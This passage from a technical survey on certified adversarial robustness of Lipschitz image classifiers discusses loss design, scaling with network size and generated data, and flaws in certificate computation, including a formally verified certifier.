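Prach and Lampert subtract an offset u from the correct logit and divide all the logits by a temperature t. With y for the correct class, their loss is

loss = −t · log [ exp((f_y − u)/t) / ( exp((f_y − u)/t) + Σ exp(fᵢ/t) ) ],

where the sum runs over the wrong classes.

The correct logit must exceed every other logit by more than the offset u before the loss treats the image as correctly classified. A 1-Lipschitz network needs a margin of √2·r to certify a radius r, so setting u to √2·r targets that radius. Lipschitz-margin training has the same effect but adds the offset to the wrong logits instead.

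The temperature sets how quickly training loses interest in an image once it has reached the target. With two classes and a margin m, which is negative when the prediction is wrong, the loss simplifies to t · log(1 + exp((u − m)/t)). The gradient pushes the margin up with strength

1 / (1 + exp((m − u)/t)),

which is always between 0 and 1. The table shows this strength with no offset, for a correct image with a margin of 0.2 (just enough to certify 36/255) and for an equally wrong one.

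| Temperature | Push on the correct image | Push on the wrong image | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.2 |
| 1/4 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 2.2 |
| 1/16 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 25 |
| 1/64 | 0.000003 | 1.00 | 360,000 |

At a temperature of 1/64, training focuses almost entirely on misclassified images, and an image has little influence soon after the network classifies it correctly. This favours clean accuracy but leaves margins thin. At a temperature of 1, correctly classified images have nearly as much influence as misclassified ones, so training widens margins on all images and puts less emphasis on correcting mistakes. At very high temperatures, every image has the same influence, and training simply maximises the average margin. Béthune and colleagues prove that on some problems the function with the largest average margin is barely more accurate than guessing, even though the classes do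 not overlap.

Prach and Lampert use u = √2 and t = 1/4 by default, aiming for a radius of 1, seven times the usual radius. In the two-class case, the push is 0.97 at a margin of 0.5, and falls to 0.5 at a margin of √2 and 0.09 at a margin of 2. They then trained a small AOL network on CIFAR-10 with u and t scaled up or down together.

| Target radius | Temperature | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
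|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 1/64 | 79.8% | 45.3% | 16.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| 1/4 | 1/16 | 77.4% | 63.0% | 47.6% | 33.0% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 1/4 | 70.4% | 62.6% | 55.0% | 47.9% | 22.2% |
| 4 | 1 | 59.8% | 55.5% | 50.9% | 46.5% | 30.8% |
| 16 | 4 | 48.2% | 45.2% | 42.2% | 39.4% | 28.6% |

The networks with target radii of 1/4 and 1 are almost tied at 36/255, but the network with the smaller target is 7 points ahead on clean accuracy and the other is 15 points ahead at 108/255. A paper that reports robustness only at the usual radius of 36/255 would hide this trade-off. The target can also be too large, since the network with a target of 16 is worse than the one with a target of 4 in every column.

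The table also helps to explain why published AOL networks do so well at large radii. AOL's published score at 108/255 is 16 points higher than CPL's, but with a target of 1/4, the small AOL network scores within 1.5 points of CPL at every radius up to 108/255. Most of the 16-point difference therefore seems to come from the loss rather than the layer.

### Temperature and the Lipschitz constant

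Dividing a 1-Lipschitz network's logits by t gives a network with a Lipschitz constant of up to 1/t. Cross-entropy at a temperature of 1/16 is therefore the same, up to a constant factor, as ordinary cross-entropy on a network with a Lipschitz constant of up to 16. Likewise, the five AOL networks are equivalent to networks with Lipschitz constants of up to 16, 4, 1, 1/4 and 1/16, all trained with u = √2 and t = 1/4.

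The rescaling matters only during training, because it does not change the certified radii of a finished network. A larger allowed Lipschitz constant lets the network reach a low loss with a smaller certified radius, so it can fit difficult images more easily.

Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, use this equivalence to choose the constant automatically. Their criterion is calibration, which means, for example, that 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence should be correct. A tightly constrained network is underconfident because its logits cannot move far apart. If the top logit is 1 above nine equal logits, its class gets a probability of only 23%.

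Calibrating a finished network usually means finding the temperature T that makes its probabilities best fit a held-out set of images. LiST does this after every epoch and then divides the allowed Lipschitz constant L by T. This tightens the constraint when the network is overconfident (T above 1) and loosens it when the network is underconfident. On CIFAR-10, L settled at about 34.7, and starting values from 0.01 to 10 led to final values within 3% of each other. The network spreads this constant over 18 layers, so each can stretch distances by a factor of about 1.22.

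Calibrating a 1-Lipschitz network once and retraining with the resulting scale factor as the Lipschitz constant would not work. On CIFAR-10, multiplying the logits of a trained 1-Lipschitz network by 1.85 calibrated it best, but among networks trained with fixed Lipschitz constants, the best calibrated had L = 32. Chiron and colleagues explain that a looser constraint also makes the network more accurate, which justifies higher confidence.

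The table shows their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks, here with a radius of 0.5, more than three times the certified radius.

| Network | Clean | Calibration error | Under AutoAttack, 0.5 | Certified, 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 93.0% | 4.7 | 0.3% | – |
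| L = 1 | 63.1% | 23.0 | 47.5% | 55.9% |
| L = 4 | 78.2% | 13.5 | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| L = 16 | 85.5% | 3.2 | 46.1% | 47.2% |
| L = 32 | 86.7% | 1.6 | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| L = 128 | 88.6% | 5.5 | 32.8% | 0.8% |
| LiST, offset 0 | 86.6% | 0.8 | 43.3% | 34.5% |
| LiST, offset 3 | 76.9% | 1.2 | 53.0% | 63.1% |

The default choice, a 1-Lipschitz network with ordinary cross-entropy, is worse than the network with L = 4 on all four measures. The network with L = 128 has almost no useful certificates, but it still classifies 32.8% of images correctly under a much larger attack than the certificates would need to cover. Its slope near real images must be far below 128, so it is much more robust than its certificates guarantee.

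The calibrated network in Chiron and colleagues' paper certifies 34.5% of images, while other settings certify over 60%, so calibration is a weak reason to prefer it if the aim is certification. An ablation in the same paper lists 25.8% for what appears to be the same setting, well outside the reported spread of 1.8 points. The paper calls the calibrated network a principled equilibrium between accuracy and robustness, but acknowledges that it need not have the highest certified accuracy and uses the offset to move towards robustness. Compared with the network with L = 4, LiST with an offset of 3 certifies one point more, loses 1.3 points of clean accuracy, and has a calibration error of 1.2 instead of 13.5. The main benefits are trustworthy confidence scores and one fewer setting to tune.

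### A separate offset for each rival class

A fixed offset asks for the same margin on every image from the first epoch, including images the network still gets wrong. EMMA, the loss that Hu and colleagues introduced with LiResNet in 2023, adjusts the demand for each image and each rival class. It first computes the radius that the network currently certifies against rival i,

κᵢ = (f_y − fᵢ) / K_yi,

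where K_yi is the margin constant for the two classes. It then limits this radius to the range from 0 to ε, which gives ε̃ᵢ, and raises each rival's logit accordingly:

loss = −log [ exp(f_y) / ( exp(f_y) + Σ exp(fᵢ + ε̃ᵢK_yi) ) ].

If the network certifies the image against rival i at radius ε, the loss adds the full εK_yi to the rival's logit. If the correct class leads by less than εK_yi, the loss raises the rival's logit to an exact tie. If the rival is ahead, the loss adds nothing, and training mainly improves classification of the image. The program must treat ε̃ᵢ as a constant when it computes gradients. Otherwise, a tied rival's raised logit would equal f_y, and training could not push that rival down.

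The three-class network from the GloRo example has logits of 3.0, 1.2 and 0.5, a margin constant of 2 and ε = 0.5. If the second class is correct, a fixed margin raises the rival logits to 4.0 and 1.5, while EMMA leaves the first at 3.0 and raises the third only to 1.2. The push on the correct logit is similar, at 0.95 with the fixed margin and 0.88 with EMMA. But the pressure to shrink the margin constant falls from 0.47 to 0.04, so with EMMA a misclassified image hardly constrains the network's slope.

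Hu and colleagues report that a fixed margin restricted their networks too much. They had to use a smaller training radius or alter the training images less to avoid underfitting, and the results were still worse overall. With EMMA, they also increase the training radius ε from a tenth of the test radius at the start of training to twice the test radius at the halfway point.

They compared EMMA with the TRADES-style GloRo loss on two architectures.

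| Benchmark | Network | Clean, TRADES-style | Clean, EMMA | Certified, TRADES-style | Certified, EMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain convolutional | 71.7% | 72.5% | 58.8% | 59.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | LiResNet | 79.6% | 80.4% | 66.2% | 66.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain convolutional | 53.4% | 50.6% | 34.0% | 35.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | LiResNet | 57.8% | 54.2% | 37.3% | 37.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Plain convolutional | 42.2% | 40.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
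| Tiny-ImageNet | LiResNet | 45.8% | 43.6% | 28.8% | 30.0% |

Hu and colleagues write that EMMA's advantage becomes clear with more classes, which fits their argument that the GloRo loss widens only one margin at a time. Certified accuracy does rise more on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, by 0.5 to 1.2 points, than on CIFAR-10, where it rises by at most 0.4. But clean accuracy improves only on CIFAR-10. It falls by 2.2 to 3.6 points on the other two, so EMMA may partly be trading clean accuracy for robustness. Giving robustness more weight in the TRADES-style loss might have had a similar effect.

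### Can every image have a wide margin?

Another approach is to reward margins directly. Certificate regularization, which Sahil Singla and colleagues introduced in 2022 for networks with SOC layers, subtracts γ times the margin from the cross-entropy of every correctly classified image. Lai and colleagues object that this reward switches on abruptly when an image becomes correct, and that its gradient grows without limit as the network becomes confident and outweighs the gradients from other images. The gradient with respect to the predicted probability does grow without limit, but the gradient with respect to the margin always has magnitude γ. The more serious problem is that the reward therefore encourages the network to increase a margin of 1.5 as strongly as a margin of 0.1.

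Lai and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz network lacks the capacity for large margins on every image, so effort spent on one image comes at the expense of others. Their argument uses Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of functions can fit random labels. They consider a loss that is 1 for a wrong prediction, falls steadily as the margin grows, and reaches 0 at a margin of τ. With probability at least 1 − δ, its average over n training images is at least

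P − 2R − 3√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

where P is the error rate on new images and R is the complexity. They also show that R is at most L/τ times the average length of the images as vectors. A small Lipschitz constant thus limits R, and a small R means that the training loss cannot fall far below P.

For real images, this bound is too weak to support the conclusion. A uniformly mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 28, so with L = 1 and τ = 1 the upper limit on R is about 28. The lower bound on the training loss is then below −50, which is uninformative because the loss is never negative. The theorem also takes the error rate P as given, so it doesn't rule out a Lipschitz network that labels every new image correctly with a wide margin.

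Their experiments are better evidence. In a comparison of three losses, no training image had a margin above 2.0, even when they increased γ. This limit probably comes from the network and its training rather than the Lipschitz constraint itself, because the distances between CIFAR-10 images would allow some 1-Lipschitz function to have margins of at least 2.29 on 95% of them. But for the networks that training actually produces, the choice of which margins to widen seems to matter.

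### Logit annealing

Lai and colleagues' logit annealing loss reduces the push on images that already have wide margins. It takes Prach and Lampert's loss and multiplies it by a factor borrowed from focal loss, an earlier loss that gives less weight to easy examples:

loss = −t · (1 − p)^β · log p,

where p is the probability of the correct class after applying the offset and temperature. Their standard settings are t = 0.75, u = 2 and β = 5. The table shows the effect of the factor on the push in the two-class case.

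| Margin | Certified radius | Push without annealing | Push with annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.92 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.50 | 0.07 |

Logit annealing strengthens the push to widen thin margins and nearly removes it at a margin of 2. On CIFAR-100, the distribution of certified radii changed as intended. The median radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularization and 0.284 with logit annealing. Certificate regularization also increased the variance of the radii from 0.073 to 0.100, which suggests that much of its gain went to images that already had wide margins. With logit annealing, the variance was 0.080.

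Lai and colleagues also compared logit annealing with ordinary cross-entropy in a ten-layer convolutional network with BRO layers.

| Benchmark | Loss | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 77.5% | 62.1% | 44.8% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Logit annealing | 76.9% | 63.4% | 47.2% | 32.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 48.5% | 34.1% | 22.6% | 14.4% |
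| CIFAR-100 | Logit annealing | 48.6% | 35.4% | 24.5% | 16.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Cross-entropy | 38.0% | 26.3% | 17.0% | 10.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Logit annealing | 39.4% | 28.1% | 18.2% | 11.6% |

With the new loss, certified accuracy rose by 1.3 to 1.8 points at the usual radius, with little or no loss of clean accuracy. But the loss adds an offset, a temperature and annealing, and the annealing may contribute little. When Lai and colleagues varied β from 1 to 7 on CIFAR-100, certified accuracy at 36/255 stayed between 35.5% and 35.7%. At 108/255 it fell from 17.2% to 16.1%, as we would expect from a loss that does less to widen margins that are already wide. They did not test β = 0, which would turn annealing off and show how much the offset and temperature achieve alone.

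In larger networks that already used EMMA, adding logit annealing helped most on the harder benchmarks. Certified accuracy at 36/255 rose from 26.9% to 29.0% for BRONet on Tiny-ImageNet and from 35.3% to 36.6% for LiResNet on ImageNet. For the larger BRONet, it rose only from 70.2% to 70.6% on CIFAR-10 and stayed at 40.2% on CIFAR-100. This fits the capacity argument, since a network has less capacity for wide margins when the images are harder to classify.

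### The same setting in image segmentation

The balance between accuracy and robustness also depends on temperature when a network labels every pixel instead of the whole image. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) built a Lipschitz version of DeepLabV3, a standard network for this task, and trained it on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. With a temperature chosen for accuracy, it labelled 92.1% of pixels correctly, compared with 94.4% for the unconstrained version, but its margins were too thin to certify anything useful. The accuracy gap was wider, 51.8% against 64.6%, when measured as the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by their union, with every class counted equally.

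They therefore trained the networks they certified at temperatures that favoured wider margins. For Cityscapes they multiplied the logits by 20 (t = 1/20 in the notation above). They also trained a small network on pet photographs at several temperatures and measured the minimum perturbation needed to change half of its pixel labels. As with whole-image classifiers, changing the temperature traded accuracy against this measure of robustness.

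Certifying an image with many pixels is different because one perturbation has to change all the targeted labels at once. Under the ℓ2 distance, an attack of size ε can change a set of pixel labels only if the squares of their certified radii add up to at most ε². The program counts how many correctly labelled pixels fit within this limit, starting with the smallest radius. If every pixel had a radius of 0.01, an attack of size 0.1 could change at most 100 labels. In an image with 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, a radius of about 0.0003 per pixel is enough to protect 90% of the labels from the same attack, so even small radii are useful.

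The Cityscapes network certified an average of 81.8% of pixels at a radius of 0.1 and 77.3% at 0.17, but the guarantees were much weaker for small objects. For the "person" class, the overlap score was 47.4% without an attack, but the guaranteed minimum at a radius of 0.1 was only 3.8%. People occupy few pixels in a street scene, so the certificate cannot rule out an attack that concentrates the whole allowed perturbation on them and erases nearly all of them from the segmentation.

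## How far do larger networks and more data reduce the cost?

Without extra training data, the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 20 to 22 points below the accuracy of good conventional networks. A LipNeXt with 512 million parameters, trained partly on generated images, cuts this gap to between 11 and 14 points. It classifies 92.7% of unaltered test images correctly, almost as many as a conventional network, and certifies 81.7% at radius 36/255. But network size and data have to increase together, because enlarging a network on a small dataset can reduce its certified accuracy even as its accuracy on unaltered images improves.

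### Wider and deeper networks

Before LipNeXt, adding layers soon stopped helping. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, note that LiResNet improved little beyond about a dozen blocks. They suspected that slight looseness in each block's Lipschitz bound multiplies with depth and over-constrains deep networks.

LipNeXt's orthogonal layers avoid most of that looseness, so Hu and colleagues could test the effect of size more directly. They trained networks of different widths (the number of channels) and depths on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and certified them at radius 1. Each row of the table doubles the number of parameters, by widening a 32-layer network on the left and by deepening a network of width 2,048 on the right.

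| Parameters | Width | Clean | Certified | Layers | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 1,024 | 40.5% | 22.9% | 8 | 30.7% | 22.4% |
| 128 million | 1,456 | 43.5% | 24.5% | 16 | 43.5% | 24.7% |
| 256 million | 2,048 | 45.8% | 26.2% | 32 | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 512 million | 2,896 | 48.5% | 28.2% | 64 | 47.0% | 26.9% |
| 1 billion | 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% | 128 | 47.5% | 26.8% |

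Each doubling of network size through added width raises certified accuracy by 1.6 to 2.0 points, with no sign of slowing. Each doubling through added depth helps less than the one before, and certified accuracy peaks at 64 layers.

But the peak may not be real. In a third experiment, Hu and colleagues kept the size at a billion parameters and varied the shape. The network with 128 layers and width 2,048 appears there too, but with 50.1% clean and 28.9% certified accuracy, and the paper does not explain the difference. If these figures are right, certified accuracy was still rising at 128 layers. The clean accuracy of 30.7% for eight layers also looks out of place, because that network's certified accuracy is close to that of the other network with 64 million parameters. The evidence on width is therefore more reliable. Among the billion-parameter networks, 32 layers worked best, but certified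 accuracy varied by only 1.4 points across shapes.

Widening the network raised clean accuracy by 11.2 percentage points and certified accuracy by 7.1. The narrowest network certified 57% of its correct answers and the widest 58%, so the wider networks certified more images mainly because they classified more correctly.

On ImageNet with all 1,000 classes, doubling the network from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy from 40.3% to 41.2% at radius 36/255 and from 21.1% to 22.4% at radius 1. It also doubled the training time per epoch. If every further doubling added another 1.3 points at radius 1, reaching 50% would take about 21 more doublings, or about two million times as many parameters. A single doubling is weak evidence, but it suggests that size alone will not eliminate the accuracy loss on ImageNet.

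### Robust overfitting

On CIFAR-10, increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its clean accuracy by 3.5 points and its certified accuracy at 36/255 by 2.0 points, but lowered its certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues report, without giving figures, that in even larger networks clean accuracy kept rising while certified accuracy fell.

They attribute the fall to robust overfitting, which Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter described in adversarially trained networks in 2020. The network becomes more robust on its training images and less robust on new ones. Clean accuracy can keep improving at the same time, so monitoring it does not reveal the problem. A Lipschitz bound does not prevent this, because the decision boundary can still bend around individual training images. A new image can then lie close to the boundary even if every training image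 is far from it.

In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert trained two 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 epochs, with a large offset in the loss and without the usual random cropping and flipping of images. The fully connected network certified almost every training image at radius 1, about seven times the usual radius of 36/255. Both networks did much worse on test images at every radius. Even with cropping and flipping, a 1-Lipschitz convolutional network certified 93% of training images but only 62% of test images at radius 36/255.

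This seems to contradict the recipe paper, where Hu and colleagues say LiResNet lacked the capacity even to overfit CIFAR-10. Training time may explain much of the difference, since Prach and Lampert found that robust overfitting took a great many epochs. They conclude that capacity is not the current bottleneck, but they expect larger networks to help once there is much more data.

The results on other datasets are consistent with a shortage of data. On CIFAR-100, which has as many training images as CIFAR-10, the larger LipNeXt gained 2.8 points at 36/255 but only 0.4 at 108/255. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has twice as many training images, it gained at least 2.8 points at all three radii.

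### Generated training images

Collecting more photographs in the style of CIFAR-10 is slow, so researchers generate new images instead. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into images in small steps. After training on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, it can produce any number of new images of a requested class.

In the recipe paper, Hu and colleagues varied the mix of real and generated images. Their network, CHORD LiResNet, adds eight large orthogonal dense layers to LiResNet. The table shows certified accuracy at 36/255.

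| Images in each training batch | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 69.2% | 39.0% |
| Generated only | 75.4% | 47.6% |
| One generated per real image | 76.5% | 48.5% |
| Two generated per real image | 77.1% | 49.2% |
| Three generated per real image | 78.1% | 50.1% |

The best mix of real and generated images added 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.1 on CIFAR-100. Generated images alone also worked better than real images alone. The earlier LiResNet, which had already used generated images, certified 70.0% on CIFAR-10. The final network improved on this by 8.1 points, of which 5.6 came from the new layers and 2.5 from better generated images and a better mix.

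Outside data influenced which of these generated images were used. To remove images that did not match their labels, Hu and colleagues scored each one with a classifier pre-trained on 940 million other images and discarded the lowest-scoring 20%. The filter added only 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100, so it explains little of the gain.

Adding more generated images eventually stops improving certified accuracy. For *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* (2024), Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues trained four kinds of certified network with between 50,000 and 10 million generated images. A medium-sized network with LOT layers certified 63.6% of CIFAR-10 without generated images, 68.4% with one million, 68.7% with five million and 68.5% with ten million. The last three figures are effectively equal, since they note that a different random seed or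 learning-rate schedule can change a result by 0.5 to 1 point. This plateau conflicts with Brau and colleagues' statement that certified accuracy improves monotonically with the number of generated images.

Longer training helped only with additional data. Training the largest LOT network for 600 epochs instead of 200 raised certified accuracy from 67.6% to 69.1% when generated images were included, but left it at about 64.5% without them.

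Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt on the images from the recipe paper. Lai and colleagues also used these images and report that the CIFAR-10 set contains 4 million, while Prach and Lampert report 1 million.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
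| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | No | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | Yes | 62.1% | 51.2% | 38.5% | 27.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | Yes | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |

On CIFAR-10, training on generated images raised certified accuracy by 6.0 points at the smallest radius and 11.6 at the largest, where overfitting had lowered it most. Doubling the network's size then added 2.5 points at 36/255 but less than one point at the larger radii. BRONet, with 68 million parameters and generated images, reaches 54.5% certified accuracy at 108/255. A network more than seven times as large scores only 1.3 points higher at that radius.

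The larger LipNeXt network has a clean accuracy of 92.7%, half a point below the 93.2% average of AirBench94, the fast conventional setup, and 2.6 points below the best conventional network mentioned earlier. Neither conventional network used generated images, so the comparison favours LipNeXt. Even so, most of the remaining accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 is the 11-point gap between LipNeXt's clean and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy is still 12 points below the 75.6% of a conventional network.

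Adding generated images to the training data can also raise certified accuracy about as much as adding many parameters. On ImageNet, Lai and colleagues trained the 86-million-parameter BRONet with 2 million generated images added, and its certified accuracy at 36/255 rose from 37.6% to 40.7%. Without generated images, LipNeXt needed a billion parameters to reach 40.3%. Hu and colleagues report no ImageNet result that combines LipNeXt with generated images.

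### Why generated images help

Images generated by a diffusion model help surprisingly much, given that the model was trained on the same 50,000 photographs available to the classifier. Hu and colleagues argue that this is because generated images are easier to classify on average. They think a Lipschitz network uses much of its limited capacity to memorise unusual photographs and ones close to the decision boundary, so mixing in easier images leaves more capacity for a robust boundary. They support this with the observation that training accuracy rises faster on generated images.

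Altstidl and colleagues instead point to overfitting. Across their networks, the gain in certified accuracy was larger where generated images narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy more. They also removed dropout, a method for reducing overfitting, from SortNet, a network with certified robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations. This lowered certified accuracy from 39.7% to 37.4% without generated images but raised it slightly, from 41.3% to 41.7%, with them. The images may have reduced overfitting enough to make dropout unnecessary.

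LipNeXt's results suggest that overfitting limits large networks more than a lack of capacity does. Making the network larger without new data lowered certified accuracy, which should not have happened if capacity were the main problem. Smaller networks may still lack capacity, and both explanations can be true.

### What one more doubling of the data is worth

Prach and Lampert measured the effect of real data by training on random subsets of CIFAR-10. They trained for proportionally more epochs on smaller subsets, so every network received the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by "about 5%". They read this figure off a nearly straight line on a graph with a logarithmic scale for dataset size, so it means about five percentage points. More computation on the same images also helped, but much less, and the benefit levelled off.

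The straight line is only the middle of an S-shaped curve. On CIFAR-100, certified accuracy barely rises while the training set is very small. On MNIST, the curve flattens as certified accuracy nears 100%.

Prach and Lampert prove that learning a robust classifier can require far more data than learning an accurate one, even when a perfect robust classifier exists.

1. Each input has 22 large features, which are 1 or −1 at random. An arbitrary rule assigns a label, also 1 or −1, to each of the 4.2 million possible combinations.
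2. A 23rd feature equals the label multiplied by a tiny number δ. Its sign gives the label, so a classifier that reads only this feature is always right.
3. An attacker can set the tiny feature to zero with a change of size δ. A robust classifier therefore has to know the rule.
4. The 50,000 examples reveal the label of at most 1.2% of the combinations. For the rest, the learner can only guess, so its robust accuracy averaged over all possible rules is at most 50.6%.

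Each additional large feature doubles the number of combinations, so the data needed grows exponentially. A classifier that is both accurate and robust exists here, unlike in the problem Tsipras and colleagues constructed, but the learner has too few examples to find it.

CIFAR-10 is much less extreme, but its images also contain faint signals that help to classify them. Prach and Lampert split the images into 3,072 principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. The components after the first 512 together hold only 2% of the variance, yet a conventional network trained on them alone reached 85% test accuracy. A robust classifier can make little use of such faint signals, because a small perturbation can overwrite them. The first 16 components hold 72% of the variance, but a conventional network reached only 43% with them. When Prach and Lampert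 kept the first 16 components and those after the first 512, but removed the ones in between, conventional test accuracy was 86% and certified accuracy was 35%, compared with 94% and 62% on complete images.

The architecture does not seem to be the obstacle to higher accuracy. Prach and Lampert changed only the loss and trained the same network design to either 93.2% clean accuracy with no certificates or 76.8% clean accuracy with 61.7% certified accuracy.

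If certified accuracy kept rising by five points per doubling beyond 50,000 images, going from 62% to 80% would take about 600,000 real photographs, and reaching 93% would take about 3.7 million. These estimates are optimistic because the curve has to flatten before it reaches 100%. A million or more generated images added 6.0 points to LipNeXt, which at the same rate would take only about 1.2 doublings, or roughly 65,000 extra photographs. However, the rate comes from smaller networks and may differ for LipNeXt.

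Prach and Lampert offer a tentative explanation for the logarithmic trend. A classifier probably does better on a test image when a similar training image exists, and the distance to the nearest training image shrinks very slowly as the dataset grows. On CIFAR-10, this distance falls as though the images had about 28 independent dimensions. Doubling the dataset shortens the distance by only 2.4%, and halving the distance takes about 270 million times as many images. They estimate that a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image would need at least 10³¹ training images before the nearest one was typically within a distance of about 1. Neural networks generalise better than such a classifier, so the estimate is not a limit for them.

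The compute requirements of adversarial training rise similarly steeply. Brau and colleagues cite a scaling law in which accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 levels off at about 90%. Training the network that reached 74% took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and closing the gap to 90% would take about 10³⁰, or roughly a billion times as many.

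## What do the certificates guarantee in practice?

The theorem behind the margin certificate assumes that K is a true upper bound on the Lipschitz constant and that the network computes with exact real numbers. In practice, a program may use a value of K that is slightly too low, and it rounds almost every number it computes. For ordinarily trained networks, these errors seem to produce few false certificates at the usual radii, but someone who controls a network's weights can exploit them. Even a sound certificate covers only small input changes of one kind, and it doesn't guarantee that the predicted label is correct.

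### Estimates that are too low

Because power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, stopping it early makes the certified radius too large, and the errors multiply across layers.

Suppose a network's margin constant is the product of three spectral norms, and each of the three layers has singular values 2 and 1, so the true product is 8. If one round of power iteration estimates each norm as 1.96, the computed product is about 7.5. For an image with a margin of 1.1, the program then reports a certified radius of 0.147, which exceeds the usual radius of 36/255, or 0.141. The correct radius is 0.138. If the layers' directions of greatest stretch align, a perturbation of size 0.14 can reduce the margin by 1.12 and change the certified label.

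Tobler and colleagues also point out that the iteration can fail if its starting vector is at right angles to the direction the layer stretches most. In the example, it would then return 1 instead of 2, however long it ran. A random starting vector makes this very unlikely, but not impossible.

### Flaws in the GloRo code

Tobler, Syeda and Murray found three ways to make Leino and colleagues' public code issue false certificates. The most damaging exploits power iteration, which the code uses to estimate a layer's norm. Each round should rescale a vector to length 1 by dividing it by its length, but the code adds 10⁻⁹ to the length first to avoid dividing by zero. If a layer's weights are very small, the vector can be much shorter than 10⁻⁹, so the rescaled vector is still too short and the estimated norm is too low.

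To demonstrate this, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network with no robustness training. They repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last layer. The two changes cancel, so the network's predictions and true Lipschitz constant stayed essentially the same, but the code's estimate of the constant became far too small. The code reported 98.4% certified accuracy at radius 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the images it had certified.

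Another flaw is that the code leaves out any rival class whose logit equals the largest one when it computes the abstain logit, which should compare the predicted class with every rival. If all the logits are equal, no rival remains, and the code certifies the input at any radius, although the input lies exactly on the decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can find such inputs by gradient search. The last flaw is that the computed Lipschitz constants can round to zero when the weights are about 10⁻³⁸, near the smallest that the usual 32-bit format represents at full precision, and the code then certifies everything.

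An attacker must control the weights or specially craft an input to exploit these flaws, so the flaws matter most to people who use networks from untrusted sources. They are not evidence that the published GloRo scores are badly wrong.

### A certifier with a proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They proved that if their program certifies an output at radius ε, no perturbation up to ε can change the label of any input that produces that output. The proof covers both the code that computes the Lipschitz constants and the code that compares them with the margins. It assumes a few standard facts about vectors and matrices, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The program calculates with exact fractions, which keeps rounding errors out of the certificate.

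The table compares its certified accuracy with that of the GloRo code on the same networks. Fashion-MNIST contains small grey pictures of clothing.

| Benchmark and radius | Clean | Certified, GloRo code | Certified, verified program | Time to compute the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.41% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.57% | 79.54% | 20 minutes |
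| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 57.7% | 36.17% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

The program computes the bounds once per network and then needs about 8 milliseconds per image. Verification lowers certified accuracy by at most 0.22 points. The restriction to dense ReLU networks without biases lowers it more, because the program cannot certify the 2021 GloRo Net that reached 58.4% on CIFAR-10, which uses convolutions and MinMax.

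### Bounding the spectral norm from above

The verified program replaces power iteration with Gram iteration, which Blaise Delattre and colleagues introduced in 2023 for convolutional layers. Starting from the layer's matrix M₀, each round computes

Mₖ₊₁ = MₖᵀMₖ,

which squares every singular value. After n rounds, the program computes the Frobenius norm of Mₙ, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This is never smaller than the spectral norm. Taking n further square roots undoes the squaring and gives an upper bound on the spectral norm of M₀. The bound tightens quickly because repeated squaring makes the largest singular value dominate the sum.

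For a matrix with singular values 2 and 1, the two methods give these results.

| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.58 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.96 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Stopping Gram iteration early is safe because it only makes the certified radius smaller than necessary. But each round multiplies whole matrices, and the entries grow quickly. Tobler and colleagues' program rescales the matrix in every round, cuts its entries to 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the error this causes. The matrix products are slow because they use exact fractions, so CIFAR-10 took 19 hours.

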